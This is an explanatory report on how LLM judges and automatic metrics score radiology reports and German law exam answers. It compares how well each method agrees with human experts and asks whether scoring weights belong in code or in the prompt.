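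Setting up the task also takes expert time, because someone has to decide what matters before writing it into the judge prompt or the metric formula. Medicine and law are examples of how much of that work carries over to a new task.

### Radiology reports

Researchers who build systems that write radiology reports compare each draft with a radiologist's report. Some errors are harmless and others could kill a patient, so the weight given to each error matters a great deal.

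RadCliQ (2023) combines several older metrics, including BLEU and measures of whether two reports mention the same findings, using weights fitted to predict how many errors radiologists would count. The counts come from ReXVal, in which six radiologists counted the errors in 200 pairs of chest X-ray reports. *FineRadScore* (2024) notes that RadCliQ's developers trained it on part of ReXVal and kept 40 pairs for testing.

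GREEN, from Ostmeier and colleagues, has a language model list the errors and sort them into clinically significant and insignificant ones. Code then calculates

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

so a significant error has a weight of 1 and an insignificant one a weight of 0. The definition of "significant" is in the prompt and the arithmetic is in code. To avoid sending patient data to an outside company, the researchers trained a small model on 100,000 examples that GPT-4 had labelled.

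*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) uses four levels of importance instead of two. GPT-5.2 labels each finding using a guideline the researchers developed with chest radiologists. Code then applies weights of 1 for urgent findings, 0.5 and 0.25 for two intermediate levels, and 0 for expected or benign findings. The label can depend on the patient. For example, calcium in the aorta is benign in a 75-year-old but may need action in a 25-year-old. A fixed list of error types would need a separate entry for every such combination of finding and patient.

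Baharoon and colleagues tested how well plain and weighted error counts tracked the number of significant errors radiologists had found in four groups of 50 ReXVal reports. Weighting raised the rank correlation from 0.72–0.74 to 0.77–0.80. Much of that gain could come from ignoring benign errors, which the radiologists' count also leaves out, so the result is little evidence that the intermediate weights help.

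### From chest X-rays to CT scans

In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 300 reports on CT scans of the chest and abdomen and tested all these metrics on it. These reports are longer than X-ray reports and contain more measurements. Two radiologists read each one. In the paper's own metric, also called RadMatch, a model extracts the findings from both reports, matches them and grades the differences, and then code counts the errors. The table shows each metric's rank correlation with the radiologists' total error counts.

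| Method | Chest X-ray (ReXVal) | Body CT |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| One call to RadMatch's judge | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Radiologists with one another | 0.81 | 0.69 |

On CT, the metric with fitted weights lost almost all of its agreement with the radiologists. Its X-ray figure was probably too high, since the 200 pairs include those used to fit it. But refitting the weights for CT probably wouldn't help much, because the metric combines BLEU, ROUGE and a measure of shared findings, and each of these correlated with the radiologists' counts at 0.08 or less on CT.

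GREEN's performance also dropped sharply, even though it uses a language model to find errors and a prompt to define their importance. CRIMSON's performance dropped much less, although its guideline is just as specific to chest X-rays. The most likely reason is that GREEN uses a small model trained mostly on chest X-rays, while CRIMSON uses GPT-5.2. Describing criteria in words helps with a new task only if the model understands the new material.

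Part of the difference on X-rays comes from the formulas. GREEN's score is a ratio, while RadMatch and the radiologists counted errors. When Ostmeier and colleagues added up the errors their model had found, the correlation on ReXVal rose from 0.63 to 0.79, the same as RadMatch's. However, raw counts penalise a report for being long. *RaTEScore* (2024) points out that ReXVal reports of under 10 words often have no errors, while those of over 25 words average more than three.

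### Whether the model can judge significance itself

Among the medical methods, the single call in the table comes closest to letting the judge choose the weights. Corbière and colleagues asked the same model, Gemma 4 31B, to read both reports and return the number of clinically significant errors. On CT, its counts agreed with the radiologists' counts of significant errors about as well as RadMatch did, at 0.42 against 0.45.

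But the model seems to have counted nearly all errors, significant or not. It reported an average of 2.40 significant errors per CT report, while radiologists found 0.77 significant errors and 2.64 errors in total. Its count also correlated with the number of insignificant errors at 0.46, slightly more than with the number of significant ones. RadMatch's count averaged 1.15 and correlated with the number of insignificant errors at only 0.17. This explains why the single call did so well in the table, which measures agreement on all errors.

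The result doesn't hold on a third benchmark, of X-ray reports written by AI. Radiologists found 3.94 significant errors per report, and the single call's count (3.43) was closer to theirs than RadMatch's (2.18). RadMatch also gave the model worked examples and a detailed definition of each level of importance, so the two methods differ in more than whether the model or a formula applies the weights.

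In an older and cruder test, Ostmeier and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly which of two reports was better, and it agreed with radiologists 23 percent of the time. Applying GREEN's formula to GPT-4's error counts raised agreement to 68 percent. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so 23 percent suggests a problem with the replies, such as many ties, as much as poor judgement.

People also find it difficult to judge significance. On the CT reports, radiologists' counts of all errors correlated at 0.69, but those of significant errors correlated at only 0.40. When radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 other studies, they confirmed 93.6 percent of the errors it had counted, but agreed that an error was significant in only 75 of 100 cases. Finding errors therefore seems to carry over to new material better than weighing them.

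Existing labels don't necessarily help with writing judge instructions for a new task. *ReEvalMed* (2025) notes that ReXVal records how many errors the radiologists considered significant but not why. A designer can fit a weight to those counts but can't use them to write an instruction for a different organ.

A general definition saves the most work. The prompt in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (2026) defines a significant error as one likely to affect medical interpretation or patient management, and this definition applies to any scan. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) describes a more laborious method, in which a second call rates the severity of each error using criteria written for that aspect of the report. RadMatch falls between the two because its four levels of importance stay the same, but each new region or type of scan needs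 new examples, which radiologists have to review.

Those examples make every call longer. RadMatch uses about 53,000 input tokens and 3,100 output tokens for each pair of CT reports. At GPT-5.4's prices, 1,000 pairs would cost about $178 before the discounts that providers often give for repeated text. The researchers instead ran an open model on two consumer graphics cards, which took 50 seconds per pair, or 4 seconds per pair with 32 pairs in parallel.

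### German law exams

In the legal case, the weights are in the prompt. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, built a benchmark of German legal reasoning with 596 exam cases and 531 short questions. For the exam cases, the judge reads the facts, a reference solution and the answer, then awards points on ten dimensions:

| Dimension | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Correct result | 20 |
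| Legal knowledge | 15 |
| Application of the law to the facts | 15 |
| Issues identified | 10 |
| Legal basis | 10 |
| Focus and depth | 10 |
| Method | 10 |
| Organisation | 5 |
| Terminology | 3 |
| Formalities, such as citations | 2 |

The prompt has the judge add up the points, convert the total to the German scale of 0 to 18 and decide whether the answer passes. The researchers, who include legal experts, based these priorities on German grading practice. Because the judge reports all ten scores, code could add them equally well and could apply different weights later.

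Some of the instructions are not weights and would be much harder to move into code, because applying them requires following the student's argument. The judge should not punish the same mistake twice, so if a student wrongly decides that a contract is valid, it should grade the rest of the argument as if the contract were valid. It should also give comparable credit to a defensible solution that differs from the reference.

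Even within German law, the rubric didn't fit every task. For the short questions, Nagl and colleagues wrote a second, four-part rubric in which the correct result counts for 40 points instead of 20. They also tell the judge that a wrong yes-or-no decision substantially limits the maximum score, but don't give the limit. They warn against using the benchmark's scores in other legal systems.

To check the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, three people graded each of 45 exam solutions without knowing who or what had written them. The author of each task also graded its solutions, bringing the total to 180 reviews. The judge's scores correlated with the average human grade at 0.76 on the 30 solutions written by people, some with AI help, and at 0.64 on the 15 written by language models.

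Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the judge could replace a human grader. For each of five graders, the test compares how well the judge and that grader agree with the others, with some allowance for the judge's lower cost. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the graders. It won against three of the five on the human-written solutions but against none on the LLM-written ones, which the benchmark is meant to rank. All six judges the researchers tried failed on the LLM-written solutions. However, each grader marked only 7 to 11 of those solutions, so even a good judge could easily have failed.

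METEOR, a much simpler metric from 2005 that matches words between an answer and a reference, came surprisingly close even though it has no legal criteria. Its scores correlated with the human grades at about 0.72 across all 45 solutions. German exam answers follow a strict template and cite the same statutes, so a good answer shares many words with the reference solution. METEOR can't be used to explain a grade or identify a sound alternative argument, but on this evidence the ten weighted dimensions add less accuracy than their detail suggests.

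The exact weights seem to matter little for the ranking. When Nagl and colleagues dropped the three smallest dimensions, worth 10 points in total, the 12 AI systems stayed in the same order. Pass marks are less stable. With the same prompt and answers, the average pass rate ranged from 58 to 88 percent depending on the judge, so anyone who changes the judge model has to repeat at least part of the check.

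### When general advice hurts

Commey's experiments show why it is risky to use one prompt for every task, even though setting up a new task would then take almost no work. Commey tested two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on extracting data in a fixed format, answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions. Each of the three tasks had 30 cases, and the prompts differed in whether they included generic rules and stricter output requirements.

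Stricter output requirements improved data extraction for both models. But when Commey added generic rules to Qwen's prompt for the document questions, the number of correct answers fell from 26 to 9 out of 30. The 30 cases are variations on a smaller set written by hand, so they are less informative than 30 independent cases, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

Both models were using these prompts to do a task, not to judge outputs. The closest evidence for judges is that the mathematics sentence Lail and Markham added helped GPT-5.4 and hurt Claude Sonnet 4.6. Prompts therefore need retesting for each new task and model, which adds to the cost of checking.

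### Which part of the method generalises

The medical and legal systems divide the work differently:

| System | Who supplied the priorities | What a new field needs | Where the weights are |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadCliQ | Radiologists, through their error counts | New ratings and probably new component metrics | Code |
| GREEN | The prompt's definition of significance, as GPT-4 applied it | New labelled examples and retraining | Code |
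| CRIMSON | Researchers and chest radiologists, in a guideline | A new guideline and new thresholds | Code |
| RadMatch | Professional guidance and examples that radiologists reviewed | New examples | Code |
| BenGER | Legal experts, following German grading practice | A new rubric | Prompt |

Most of the gain in generality comes from describing criteria in language. RadMatch uses the same formula for a chest X-ray and an abdominal CT scan, because the formula counts only the errors that the model has labelled significant. The text that explains significance changes with the type of image. Such a formula works for any task the labels work for, so putting weights in code does not tie an evaluation to one task.

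It is also useful to let the judge decide how important an error is in each case, as with calcium in the aorta of a young patient. But the judge can express that decision as a label and code can assign the number, as in CRIMSON. None of these studies found that a judge handles a new task better when it also applies the weights. The CT results are weak evidence that it does worse, since the model that had to find, weigh and count the errors in one step hardly separated the serious ones from the rest.
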